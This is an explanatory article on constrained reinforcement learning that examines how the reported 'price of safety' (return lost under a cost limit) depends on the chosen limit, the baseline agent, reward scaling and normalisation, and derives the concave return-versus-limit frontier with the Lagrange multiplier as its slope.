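# How the measured price of safety depends on the cost limit in constrained reinforcement learning

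## Reward, cost and the cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to do a task as well as it can while keeping some measure of harm under a limit that a person has chosen. The limit usually lowers performance on the task. Researchers often compare this program with one that ignores the limit and report the lost performance as the price of safety, which depends on how strict the limit is.

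Most of the terms can be explained with a simulated robot. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, presents a suite of test environments called Safety Gym. In one, a small robot named Point drives across a flat floor, with one motor for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal area, which moves to a new place each time the robot enters it. The floor also has hazards, which are circles that the robot can drive through but should avoid. The robot's sensors detect where the goal and the hazards are, and the layout changes at random between runs, so the robot cannot rely on a memorised route.

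The program that steers the robot is the agent. At every time step it receives an observation and picks an action, and the rule by which it picks is its policy, π. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's weights. One run from start to finish is an episode, which in Safety Gym's benchmark lasts 1,000 steps. After each step the environment issues a number, the reward r_t, with a bonus for reaching the goal and a further bonus for progress towards it. The return is the total reward over an episode. Layouts differ and policies often act partly at random, so researchers work with the average over episodes:

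J_R(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

*Part 1* of an introductory course by OpenAI defines ordinary reinforcement learning as the search for the policy that maximizes this expected return. The definition doesn't account for hazards, so if the quickest way to the goal runs through one, the policy with the highest return drives through it.

### The cost signal and the constraint

Safety Gym therefore issues a second number at each step, the cost c_t, which is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 if it is not. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, and their average over episodes is J_C(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T]. For this robot J_C is simply the average number of steps per episode spent inside hazards. The designer picks a cost limit, d, and the problem becomes:

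maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

This setup is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment, with states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and its limit. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which Routledge describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while increasing throughput. One of Altman's examples is a single-server queue.

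Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the general form, which allows several costs with a separate limit on each. They assume that at least one policy meets all the limits, which a designer cannot take for granted. Ray and colleagues use a single cost that covers every kind of unsafe contact. They use plain sums of rewards and costs, whereas theoretical papers often discount them, giving less weight to those that come later. Plain sums make d easy to interpret. With their limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the robot may spend an average of 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards.

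The constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d while some of its episodes go far over d. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a limit of 25. A policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, well under the limit, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. A second policy that spends exactly ten steps in hazards in every episode has the same J_C, so the two are equally safe under the constraint. Any price of safety based on this constraint also ignores the difference between them.

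J_C can't be observed directly because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, its exact value would require averaging over infinitely many trajectories. Experimenters instead estimate it from a finite number of evaluation episodes and compare the estimate with d. An agent whose estimated cost is just under the limit may have a true cost slightly over it.

Some constraints are stricter than a limit on expected cost. Kushwaha and colleagues describe constraints that must hold at every step, such as a ceiling on the torque in a robot's joints, where one breach can ruin the hardware. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high-cost episode and on the mean cost of the worst fraction of episodes. The expected-cost constraint is still the popular choice in research, and Ray and colleagues adopted it for their benchmark.

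### Why designers do not just set a penalty

A designer could instead drop the constraint, subtract w × c_t from the reward to penalize the robot for each step in a hazard, and train as usual, with the weight w chosen in advance. This is simpler, but a designer who knows how much time in hazards is tolerable still cannot know which w will produce it. Ray and colleagues argue that no invertible map leads from a desired level of safety to the correct weight, or at least none that anyone can check before training. Too small a weight gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may prevent the agent from learning anything. They add that a fixed weight does not address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe.

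OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the suite, makes the same case with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine stays fixed and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and have the algorithm keep adjusting the fine until the car meets it.

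*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper that argues for constraints across deep learning, offers some evidence that the right weight is hard to find by trial, though the evidence comes from classifiers and not from agents. Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent, and they tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. None hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or more. The closest weight that met the requirement gave 74 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for a method that adjusted the weight during training. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer grid might well have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. The experiment is therefore evidence that the usable range is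 narrow, and a designer has no reason to look there first. In another test, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, a systematic search needed seven full training runs to find an acceptable weight.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, exactly at the limit. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is below the limit but the objective takes its worst possible value. At c = 1 both endpoints are minima, so no value of c gives a point between them. Whether a CMDP can behave like this depends on the shape of the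 curve of best attainable return against cost.

They also argue that a stated cost limit makes researchers more accountable, which bears directly on any reported price of safety. Readers can check the limit, and they can see that the problem has changed if it moves from 25 to 40. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the safety requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

The case for constraints is weaker where the quantity is a preference rather than a requirement, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. Ray and colleagues justify their choice of constraints with a saturation point, a level of cost below which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. The limit is supposed to mark that point. Some hazards have one, but where every avoided step is worth a little, a sharp limit is arbitrary and a penalty may describe the designer's wishes better. Point's hazards are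 circles on a simulated floor, and it is hard to see why 25 steps in them would be acceptable and 26 would not. Another criticism is that somebody still has to write the cost function. Ray and colleagues discuss this at some length, since an agent can meet the limit and still be unsafe if the cost function is wrong.

### The Lagrangian

A widely used family of methods brings the penalty back, but lets the training process set its weight. These methods work with the Lagrangian, a single expression that combines the objective and the constraint:

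L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant that no policy can affect, so the best policy is the one that maximises the total of r_t − λc_t. As Kushwaha and colleagues note, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an altered reward, and any standard algorithm can tackle it. Each step in a hazard costs the robot λ units of reward. (At the optimum λ is also the slope of the best return against the limit.)

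The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, measures the average cost, and then changes λ. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the basic rule as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. When cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises. When cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never under zero. Spoor and colleagues started λ at 1 and used η = 0.035. With those values and a limit of 25, an average cost of 45 would raise λ to 1.7, and an average cost of 15 at the next update would bring it down to 1.35. The rule comes to rest when the cost equals the limit, or when λ has reached zero and the agent stays within the limit without any charge. A multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign that no policy can meet the limit, as Ramirez and colleagues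 observe.

Under this rule, the limit d affects training only through λ, and the designer no longer has to guess a weight. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet the limit. Spoor and colleagues explain that λ responds to violations accumulated over time, so it can overshoot, and the cost then swings above and below the limit during training. With neural networks, the final policy may not satisfy even the average constraint, as *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* also warns. If λ ends too low, the agent exceeds the limit, and if it ends too high, the agent is more cautious than the limit requires and gives up return unnecessarily.

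### PPO and PPO-Lagrangian

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the standard reward-maximising algorithm in this field. PPO alternates between collecting data with the current policy and making several passes of gradient ascent over those data, which make actions that did better than expected more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, typically 20 per cent, because large changes based on the same data often make the policy much worse.

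PPO-Lagrangian applies the same procedure to reward minus λ times cost, and updates λ during training. If λ stays at zero, it is plain PPO. Ray and colleagues ran both on Safety Gym, with plain PPO as the unconstrained baseline. Spoor and colleagues report that PPO is still the algorithm researchers most often combine with a Lagrange multiplier.

A price of safety is easy to compute by training an agent with each of these two algorithms and subtracting one return from the other. But PPO-Lagrangian requires someone to choose the cost limit d. Safety Gym does not fix its value, and Ray and colleagues call it "a human-selected hyperparameter". Spoor and colleagues remark that in practice people often set it arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is for the task. Changing the limit from 25 to 10 or 100 would give the same robot in the same environment a different problem, and generally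 a different price of safety. This raises the question of what the return lost at a human-chosen d measures.

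## What a reported price of safety measures

To define the price of safety exactly, let π_0 be the policy of the unconstrained baseline and π_d the policy of an agent trained on the same task under the cost limit d. Researchers report the gap between their returns either as a difference or as a percentage:

price as a difference = J_R(π_0) − J_R(π_d)

price as a percentage = 100 × (J_R(π_0) − J_R(π_d)) / J_R(π_0)

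If the baseline earns 100 points per episode and the constrained agent earns 40, the price of safety is 60 points, or 60 per cent of the baseline's return. Papers often report the ratio of the two returns instead, here 0.4, which must be subtracted from 1 to get the price as a fraction.

A difference in points is hard to interpret outside its own task, because whoever wrote the reward function chose its units. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on dozens of tasks with a cost limit of 25. On one task, in which a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals, the return fell from 32.57 with PPO to 14.57 with PPO-Lagrangian, a loss of 18 points. On another, in which a simulated runner called HalfCheetah must stay under a speed limit, it fell from about 7,014 to 3,025, a loss of nearly 4,000 points. The two losses are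 55% and 57% of PPO's return. Percentages remove the units, so benchmarks that average over many tasks tend to use them.

Either formula works with optimal or trained policies. If both policies are optimal, the result is the lowest possible price. Published figures nearly always come from trained agents, so they are measured prices, which also reflect how far each agent falls short of optimal.

### What has to be fixed first

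Computing either formula requires choosing the task, the reward function and its scale, the definition of cost, the limit, the unconstrained baseline and the algorithm that trains the constrained agent. Papers usually state the limit, but the other choices are easier to overlook.

The definition of cost is a good example. By default, a step in Safety Gym has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, but Ray and colleagues also let users add up the costs of separate contacts, so that one step can cost more than 1. At the easier level of their goal task, the robot can knock over a fragile vase at no cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer suite of safety tasks, makes the cost of some hazards grow as the robot moves from the edge towards the centre. It also uses a limit of 25, but for those hazards 25 is no longer a number of steps, and a robot that only grazes the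 edges adds very little to its total cost.

The code that implements an algorithm can affect the measured price more than any of these factors. Ji and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian from two software libraries, their own and an older one from OpenAI, on a task in which a humanoid robot must not run too fast. Both versions kept the average cost under 25. Their version achieved 72 per cent of the return of unconstrained PPO and the older one achieved 7 per cent, so the price of safety was either 28 or 93 per cent for nominally the same algorithm. The comparison may be unfair to the older code, because they were promoting their own library and had good reason to tune it well. Even so, it shows that the measured price can change greatly when the task and the limit stay the same.

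### Safety Gym's figures

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. Later experiments on similar tasks have replaced its scores as a guide to what algorithms can do, but the scores are still useful because the protocol is simple and later benchmarks copied much of it.

The suite has 18 tasks with safety costs. Ray and colleagues combined three robots (Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) with three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty, the second with many more hazards. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per task that differed only in their random seed. The limit on every task was 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Ji and colleagues kept this limit, as did Tomilin and colleagues, although Safety Gym does not set one.

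Ray and colleagues compared algorithms by dividing each agent's final return on a task by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task, then averaging these ratios over tasks and seeds. PPO therefore scores 1.0. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24 over all 18 tasks, so the measured price of safety was 76 per cent.

That average combines very different results. PPO-Lagrangian kept 0.354 of the return on the nine level 1 tasks and 0.126 on the nine level 2 tasks, so the price of safety was about 65 per cent and 87 per cent. The cost limit was 25 at both levels, but it is harder to meet on level 2, where the floor is crowded with hazards. By robot, the fraction of return kept was 0.348 for Point, 0.373 for Car and 0.0 for Doggo.

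Doggo's price is 100 per cent because the constrained algorithms could not learn to walk safely. It does not show that a four-legged robot has to give up all its return to be safe. Ray and colleagues point out that plain PPO learned to walk and earned high returns, and that constrained algorithms made progress where the robot did not have to learn to walk. Doggo's zeros make up a third of the scores in the 18-task average, so the average price of 76 per cent partly reflects failed training. Ray and colleagues also warn that they tuned the algorithms by hand and that the scores are not the best each could achieve.

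Using only three seeds also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks of their own and measured how uncertain the final scores would have been with fewer seeds. The 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent of the mean on either side with three seeds, and 22 per cent with five. If a constrained agent's return is 40, plus or minus 40 per cent, and the baseline's return is exactly 100, the price of safety could be anywhere from 44 to 76 per cent. Safety Gym's overall average uses 54 runs per algorithm and should be less uncertain, but a price measured on a single task with three seeds is not very reliable.

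### Which unconstrained agent

Ray and colleagues compared every algorithm with PPO, including those not built on it. One of these was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older method that limits how far the policy can move in each update. With a Lagrange multiplier, TRPO scored 0.565 on the Point tasks, a loss of 43.5 per cent against PPO. But unconstrained TRPO scored 1.436 on the same tasks. Measured against that score, TRPO-Lagrangian kept only 0.565/1.436, or 39 per cent, and the loss rises to about 61 per cent.

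The same calculation for each robot gives the following, with returns as multiples of PPO's:

| Robot | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Loss against PPO | Loss against TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.436 | 0.565 | 43.5% | about 61% |
| Car | 1.158 | 0.374 | 62.6% | about 68% |
| Doggo | 0.688 | 0.054 | 94.6% | about 92% |

The last column is approximate because it divides one average by another, which may give a somewhat different result from averaging the losses on each task. The change of baseline lowers the price slightly for Doggo, because TRPO did worse than PPO there.

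A result from Ji and colleagues is cleaner because both comparisons use the same constrained agents, which jointly control a humanoid's body. The constrained team earned 527 points at a cost of 21, within the limit. Unconstrained teams earned 975 points when trained with MAPPO and 2,718 when trained with HAPPO. The price of safety is therefore 46 per cent measured against MAPPO and 81 per cent measured against HAPPO.

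A shared baseline puts all the constrained algorithms on the same scale, which Ray and colleagues needed for a ranking. Comparing an algorithm with its own unconstrained form shows what adding the constraint did to that algorithm. For measuring the price of the limit itself, the most defensible baseline is the best unconstrained agent anyone has trained, because the lowest possible price is calculated from the best return available. PPO was a poor substitute for that agent on the Point tasks, where TRPO beat it by 44 per cent.

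A weak baseline can make the measured price of safety negative. In one of Ji and colleagues' tasks, the Point agent drives in circles between walls that it must not cross. TRPO-Lagrangian achieved a return of 82.62 with an average cost of 6.63, while PPO, which had no cost limit, achieved 54.39, so the price is minus 52 per cent. No constrained agent can beat the best unconstrained policy, since anything it is allowed to do is also allowed without the limit. The negative price therefore means that PPO fell well short of the best possible return. Tomilin and colleagues describe PPO's score as giving only "a rough sense" of the return an agent can achieve when it ignores safety.

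### Agents that break the limit

The formula for the price doesn't account for whether the constrained agent met the constraint. On Safety Gym's Point tasks, constrained policy optimization (CPO), a version of TRPO that works out a new penalty at every update, broke the limit. Its score of 1.005 therefore only appeared to show that safety required no loss of reward. Ray and colleagues measured violations as a fraction of PPO's excess over the limit of 25, and CPO's average was 0.353, against 0.014 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Under their rules, any agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, so CPO's 1.005 ranks below PPO-Lagrangian's 0.348.

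Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) blamed the implementation and wrote that many later papers reported poor results because they used it. Under either explanation, the 1.005 does not measure the price of safety at a limit of 25, because the agent that earned it exceeded that limit.

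Smaller breaches are easy to miss in an average. Ji and colleagues report that, across six speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98 per cent and reward by only 45 per cent. Reward losses on the individual tasks range from 28 to 57 per cent. On the swimming robot's task, the average cost was 27.68, slightly over the limit, so the 45 per cent figure includes an agent that gave up less reward than full compliance would have required.

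### The zero point of reward

When the price of safety is reported as a percentage of the baseline's return, it depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is often arbitrary. Suppose a task has 1,000-step episodes, and the baseline earns 100 and the constrained agent 40. The price is then 60 per cent. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step gives every policy exactly 100 more points and leaves the costs unchanged, so the same policies are optimal, with or without the limit. But the returns are now 200 and 140, and the price is 30 per cent.

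| Added to each step's reward | Baseline return | Constrained return | Difference | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 50 | −10 | 60 | 120% |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| +0.1 | 200 | 140 | 60 | 30% |
| +0.5 | 600 | 540 | 60 | 10% |

If the added reward is B points per episode, the percentage becomes 100 × (J_R(π_0) − J_R(π_d)) / (J_R(π_0) + B), which can take almost any value depending on B. The percentage therefore depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the percentage at 60 but raises the difference from 60 to 600, so the difference depends on the unit of reward.

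*Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, a university exercise sheet, asks students to prove that in episodes of fixed length, adding a constant to all rewards only adds a constant to the values of states. The optimal policy therefore stays the same. A trained agent may still turn out differently, because standard algorithms can learn much worse when a constant is added to the rewards. When episode length varies, adding or removing a constant can change the optimal policy too. For example, if an episode ends when the robot falls over, a bonus for every step rewards staying upright.

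Such bonuses are common. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling. Its reward at each step is its forward speed plus a bonus of 1.0 for not falling, minus a small penalty for effort. If it stays up for 1,000 steps at 1 metre per second, it earns about 2,000 points, half of them from the bonus. If the height limit forces it to crouch and halves its speed, it still earns about 1,500. The measured price of safety is then 25 per cent, although the robot covers only half the distance. The bonus has a purpose in training, but distance is a better measure of how much crouching hinders the robot.

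A count of goals reached has a clear unit and a natural zero. Tomilin and colleagues traced two agents through one episode of their goal task. The PPO agent drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The other agent, trained with CRPO, a method that switches to reducing cost whenever the cost is over the limit, drove round most of the hazards and reached 31. The price of safety in this episode was two goals, or 6 per cent of the PPO agent's count. One episode is weak evidence of the average price.

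### Min–max normalisation

Another way to deal with the zero point is to measure returns against a range. This is the usual practice in offline safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded episodes and does not act in the environment during training. Liu and colleagues, who collected such recordings for 38 tasks, rescale a return R as

R_norm = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns on record for the task. They then multiply by 100, though their tables show fractions. A constant added to every return cancels out in both the numerator and the denominator. If the lowest return in the example above is −20 and the highest is 100, the baseline scores 1.0 and the constrained agent 0.5, and they keep those scores in every row of the table. A change of units cancels out too.

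The method is still in use. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) applies it with cost limits of 10 and 5, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it across several limits. Both take the two extremes from the dataset. Liu and colleagues instead fixed the extremes for each task, because they also offer filters that remove some recordings, and a filter that removed the best episode would otherwise raise every score.

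Min–max scores also have weaknesses. They can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because the extremes are only the lowest and highest returns that someone has recorded. Liu and colleagues report a score of −1.01 for two algorithms on a task with a four-legged robot, so these agents fell below the worst recorded episode by about the full width of the range. Another algorithm scored 1.05 on HalfCheetah, with a cost 18 times the limit. The highest return also comes from a single lucky episode, whereas an agent's score is an average over episodes, so even the policy that produced the record would usually score less than 1.

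More importantly, 1 − R_norm does not measure the price of safety, because the best recorded episode may have broken the limit or come from a policy trained under a looser one, and the gap below it reflects both the limit and the algorithm's failings. Measuring the price still requires an unconstrained agent scored on the same scale. The closest comparison in Liu and colleagues' results is between two agents that learn by imitation, one from all the recordings and the other from only the safe ones. Over 21 tasks, with scores averaged over three cost limits, the first scored 0.46 and the second 0.34, a loss of 12 per cent of the range, or 26 per cent of the first agent's score. However, the first agent is a weak baseline, since it copies careful and careless driving alike and does not try to maximise reward.

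Work outside safety often puts the zero at the return of an agent that acts at random. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides an agent's gain over random play by the gain of an optimal policy, using reference returns from earlier work. A price on this scale would be

100 × (J_R(π_0) − J_R(π_d)) / (J_R(π_0) − J_R(π_random))

A random policy's return seems a better zero point than the worst episode on record, because anyone can run a random policy and a score of zero then means the agent has learned nothing. On some tasks this choice hardly changes the result. On HalfCheetah, a random policy earns −289 and the reference optimum is 10,574, so the zero point moves by less than 3 per cent of the range. The choice could matter a great deal on tasks that give a large bonus for every step.

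Tomilin and colleagues measure how quickly an algorithm earns reward during training, and they divide by the best final return among the constrained algorithms instead of the return of PPO, the unconstrained agent. They explain that dividing by PPO's return would push all the constrained algorithms' scores towards zero on tasks where safety greatly reduces return. If PPO earns 100 and two constrained agents earn 20 and 15, the constrained agents score 0.20 and 0.15 when divided by PPO's return, but 1.0 and 0.75 when divided by the best constrained return. The second scale separates the algorithms better, but it hides the price of safety, because the best constrained agent scores 1.0 however much return it loses to the limit.

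### Returns near zero or below it

Dividing by the baseline's return works badly when that return is close to zero. Ray and colleagues required the returns they divided by to be strictly positive, but a positive return can still be very small. In Ji and colleagues' version of the task in which Point pushes a box, PPO earned only 0.82. RCPO, a Lagrangian method, earned 4.35 with an average cost of 23.47, which is within the limit. Its return is 5.30 times PPO's, which gives a price of minus 430 per cent. The difference of 3.53 points shows more plainly that PPO had barely learned to push the box.

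The constrained return can also be negative. When a model racing car had to push the box, PPO earned 0.50 and PPO-Lagrangian −0.20, a ratio of −0.40 and a price of 140 per cent. The price exceeds 100 per cent only because the 0.70-point loss took the return below zero, which has no special meaning on this scale. Small errors in the baseline can also change the price substantially. If PPO had earned 0.25 instead of 0.50, the price would have been 180 per cent.

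With a negative baseline, the formula gives the wrong sign. Suppose the unconstrained agent earns −50, perhaps because it is penalised for using fuel at every step, and the constrained agent earns −80. The constrained agent is 30 points worse, but the percentage is 100 × 30/(−50), or −60 per cent, which looks like a gain. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline corrects the sign, but the percentage still depends on an arbitrary zero point. For tasks like these, it is more reliable to report the difference in return, together with both raw returns and both costs. Ji and colleagues print the raw values in an appendix; without them, a reader could not tell that the ratio of 5.30 came from a baseline of less than one point.

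## The best attainable return as a function of the limit

A measured price mixes the effect of the limit with any failure of training. To isolate the effect of the limit, suppose that the agent always finds the best policy available to it, and let V(d) be the return it then earns:

V(d) = the highest J_R(π) of any policy π with J_C(π) ≤ d

The frontier is the graph of V(d), the best attainable return at limit d. With no limit, the best attainable return is V(∞), so the lowest possible price of safety at limit d is V(∞) − V(d), or 100 × (V(∞) − V(d)) / V(∞) as a percentage.

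*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) calls V the perturbation function, because it gives the new optimum when the constraint is perturbed. In operations research, Iyer and Hemachandra (2010) analysed how optimal policies respond to a change in the cost limit, which led to an improved version of an existing algorithm for finding such policies.

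### A choice of three routes

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes to its destination, each with a known return and cost per episode:

| Route | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 | 100 |
| Middle | 80 | 30 |
| Long | 30 | 5 |

The robot picks a route at the start of each episode, possibly at random. Without a limit it always takes the direct route, so V(∞) = 100. Under a limit of 65 it can no longer do that, but it can take the direct route in half of its episodes and the middle route in the other half. Its average cost is then 65 and its average return is 90, so the price of safety is 10 per cent.

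With a limit of 25, even the middle route costs too much to use every time. If the robot takes it in 80 per cent of episodes and the long route in the rest, the average cost is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 and the return is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70. A mixture of the direct and long routes could also meet the limit, but it would return only about 45. The same calculation at other limits gives:

| Limit d | Best choice | V(d) | Lowest possible price |
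|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | direct | 100 | 0% |
| 65 | half direct, half middle | 90 | 10% |
| 30 | middle | 80 | 20% |
| 25 | 80% middle, 20% long | 70 | 30% |
| 10 | 20% middle, 80% long | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | long | 30 | 70% |
| below 5 | none | none | undefined |

The graph of V consists of two straight line segments that meet at d = 30. Between d = 30 and d = 100, lowering the limit by one unit reduces the best attainable return by 20/70, or about 0.286. Between d = 5 and d = 30, it reduces the return by 50/25, or 2. The marginal price is therefore seven times as high just below d = 30 as just above it.

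Limits below 5 are infeasible, because even the long route has a cost of 5. Limits from 5 up to 100 are binding, and those of 100 or more are slack. In any CMDP, the binding range starts at the lowest cost of any policy and ends at the lowest cost at which a policy can still achieve the return V(∞). *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) describes what happens outside this range when a robot's energy use is capped. A cap that is too small makes the problem infeasible and destabilises training. If the cap is too large, energy use has no effect on the policy.

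The limit stops affecting the best attainable return once it reaches the cost of the best unconstrained policy, which can be well below the highest cost any policy can incur. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) treats a budget as binding if the lowest-cost policy stays under it and the highest-cost policy exceeds it. That works in marketing as long as extra spending brings in extra sales. But a robot's highest-cost policy might be to park in a hazard for all 1,000 steps, which earns nothing. If the best unconstrained policy has a cost of 60, a limit of 900 is slack, even though the parked robot would exceed it.

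### Why the frontier is concave

The best attainable return, V, never falls as the limit rises, because every policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 30. V is also concave, which means that each further unit of tightening lowers V by at least as much as the unit before. Concavity is less obvious because, as *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2021) points out, return is not a concave function of the policy.

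Suppose a robot earns one point only if it chooses "go" at two junctions in a row. If it goes with probability p at each junction independently, its expected return is p². A policy that always goes earns 1, and a policy that always stops earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives p = 0.5 and an expected return of 0.25, half the average of the two policies' returns. The robot can raise its expected return to 0.5 by tossing a coin at the first junction and repeating the same action at the second.

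To average policies correctly, one has to average how often each of them takes each action in each state. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, write μ(s, a) for the long-run fraction of time that an agent spends in state s taking action a. If r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the reward and cost of that action, and p(s′, b, s) is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action b, the best policy solves this problem:

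maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

1. Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d
2. Σ_a μ(s, a) = Σ_{s′, b} μ(s′, b) p(s′, b, s) for every state s
3. μ(s, a) ≥ 0, and all the μ(s, a) add up to 1

Condition 1 is the cost limit per step, so a limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 becomes 0.025. Condition 2 requires the agent to enter each state as often as it leaves it, which rules out frequencies that no policy could produce. Condition 3 ensures that the values μ(s, a) are valid fractions of time. The expressions no longer contain products of probabilities, such as p². Each is a weighted sum of the unknowns μ(s, a), so the problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

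The solution is a table of frequencies μ(s, a). Singh and colleagues convert it into a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b). In the junction example, the averaged policy goes on from the first junction half the time and always goes on from the second if it gets there, so the formula gives probabilities of 0.5 and 1, the same as the single coin toss. Li and colleagues' algorithm uses a discounted version of this formula to combine the policies from successive training rounds into one.

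Singh and colleagues assume that every fixed policy eventually settles into the same recurring set of states from any starting point. For episodes of fixed length, the same method works with expected visit counts, as long as the state includes the step number.

Concavity now takes only a few lines. Let π_1 be the best policy at limit d_1 and π_2 the best at limit d_2, and average their frequencies with weights θ and 1 − θ. The averaged frequencies still satisfy conditions 2 and 3, so some policy produces them. Reward and cost are weighted sums of frequencies, so this policy earns θV(d_1) + (1 − θ)V(d_2) and its cost is at most θd_1 + (1 − θ)d_2. The best policy at that limit can only do as well or better:

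V(θd_1 + (1 − θ)d_2) ≥ θV(d_1) + (1 − θ)V(d_2)

This inequality is the definition of concavity. Paternain and colleagues use the same argument for continuous states and actions, with integrals in place of sums. They rely on an earlier theorem that the set of attainable frequencies is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members.

In a finite problem V also consists of straight segments. Without condition 1, the attainable frequencies form a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Plotting the cost and return of every attainable policy gives a polygon, and the binding part of V is its upper left boundary. Every point on an edge of the polygon is a mixture of the two corners at its ends, so with a single cost limit the best agent never has to mix more than two deterministic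 policies. In the route example it mixes direct with middle, or middle with long.

Concavity also lets a reader bound the price at limits where nobody has calculated it. If the price is 20 per cent at a limit of 30 and zero at 100, it can be at most 10 per cent at 65, halfway between them. Below 30, these two figures set only a minimum. At a limit of 10, the price must be at least 25.7 per cent, and in the example it is 60 per cent.

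### The multiplier as a marginal price

The Lagrange multiplier gives the slope of the frontier. To see why, fix a limit d and let the agent maximise the Lagrangian for some λ of zero or more:

D(λ) = the highest value of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) over all policies π

For every λ, D(λ) is an upper bound on V(d). The policy that earns V(d) meets the limit, so the term subtracted in its Lagrangian is zero or negative. Its Lagrangian is therefore at least V(d), and so is D(λ). Let λ* be the value of λ that gives the lowest bound. The duality gap is D(λ*) − V(d).

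At a limit of 25, the Lagrangian is 100 − 75λ for the direct route, 80 − 5λ for the middle route and 30 + 20λ for the long route. D(λ) is the largest of the three. Its minimum is 70, at λ = 2, where the middle and long routes tie. V(25) is also 70, so the duality gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if the reward and cost functions are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Their proof combines the concavity of V with a standard theorem of convex analysis. Policies must also be allowed to randomise, because the concavity argument uses averaged policies.

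When the gap is zero, V(d) = D(λ*), and by the definition of D every policy π satisfies

J_R(π) ≤ V(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d)

Now choose any other limit d′ and apply this to the best policy under it. That policy earns V(d′) and its cost is at most d′, so

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

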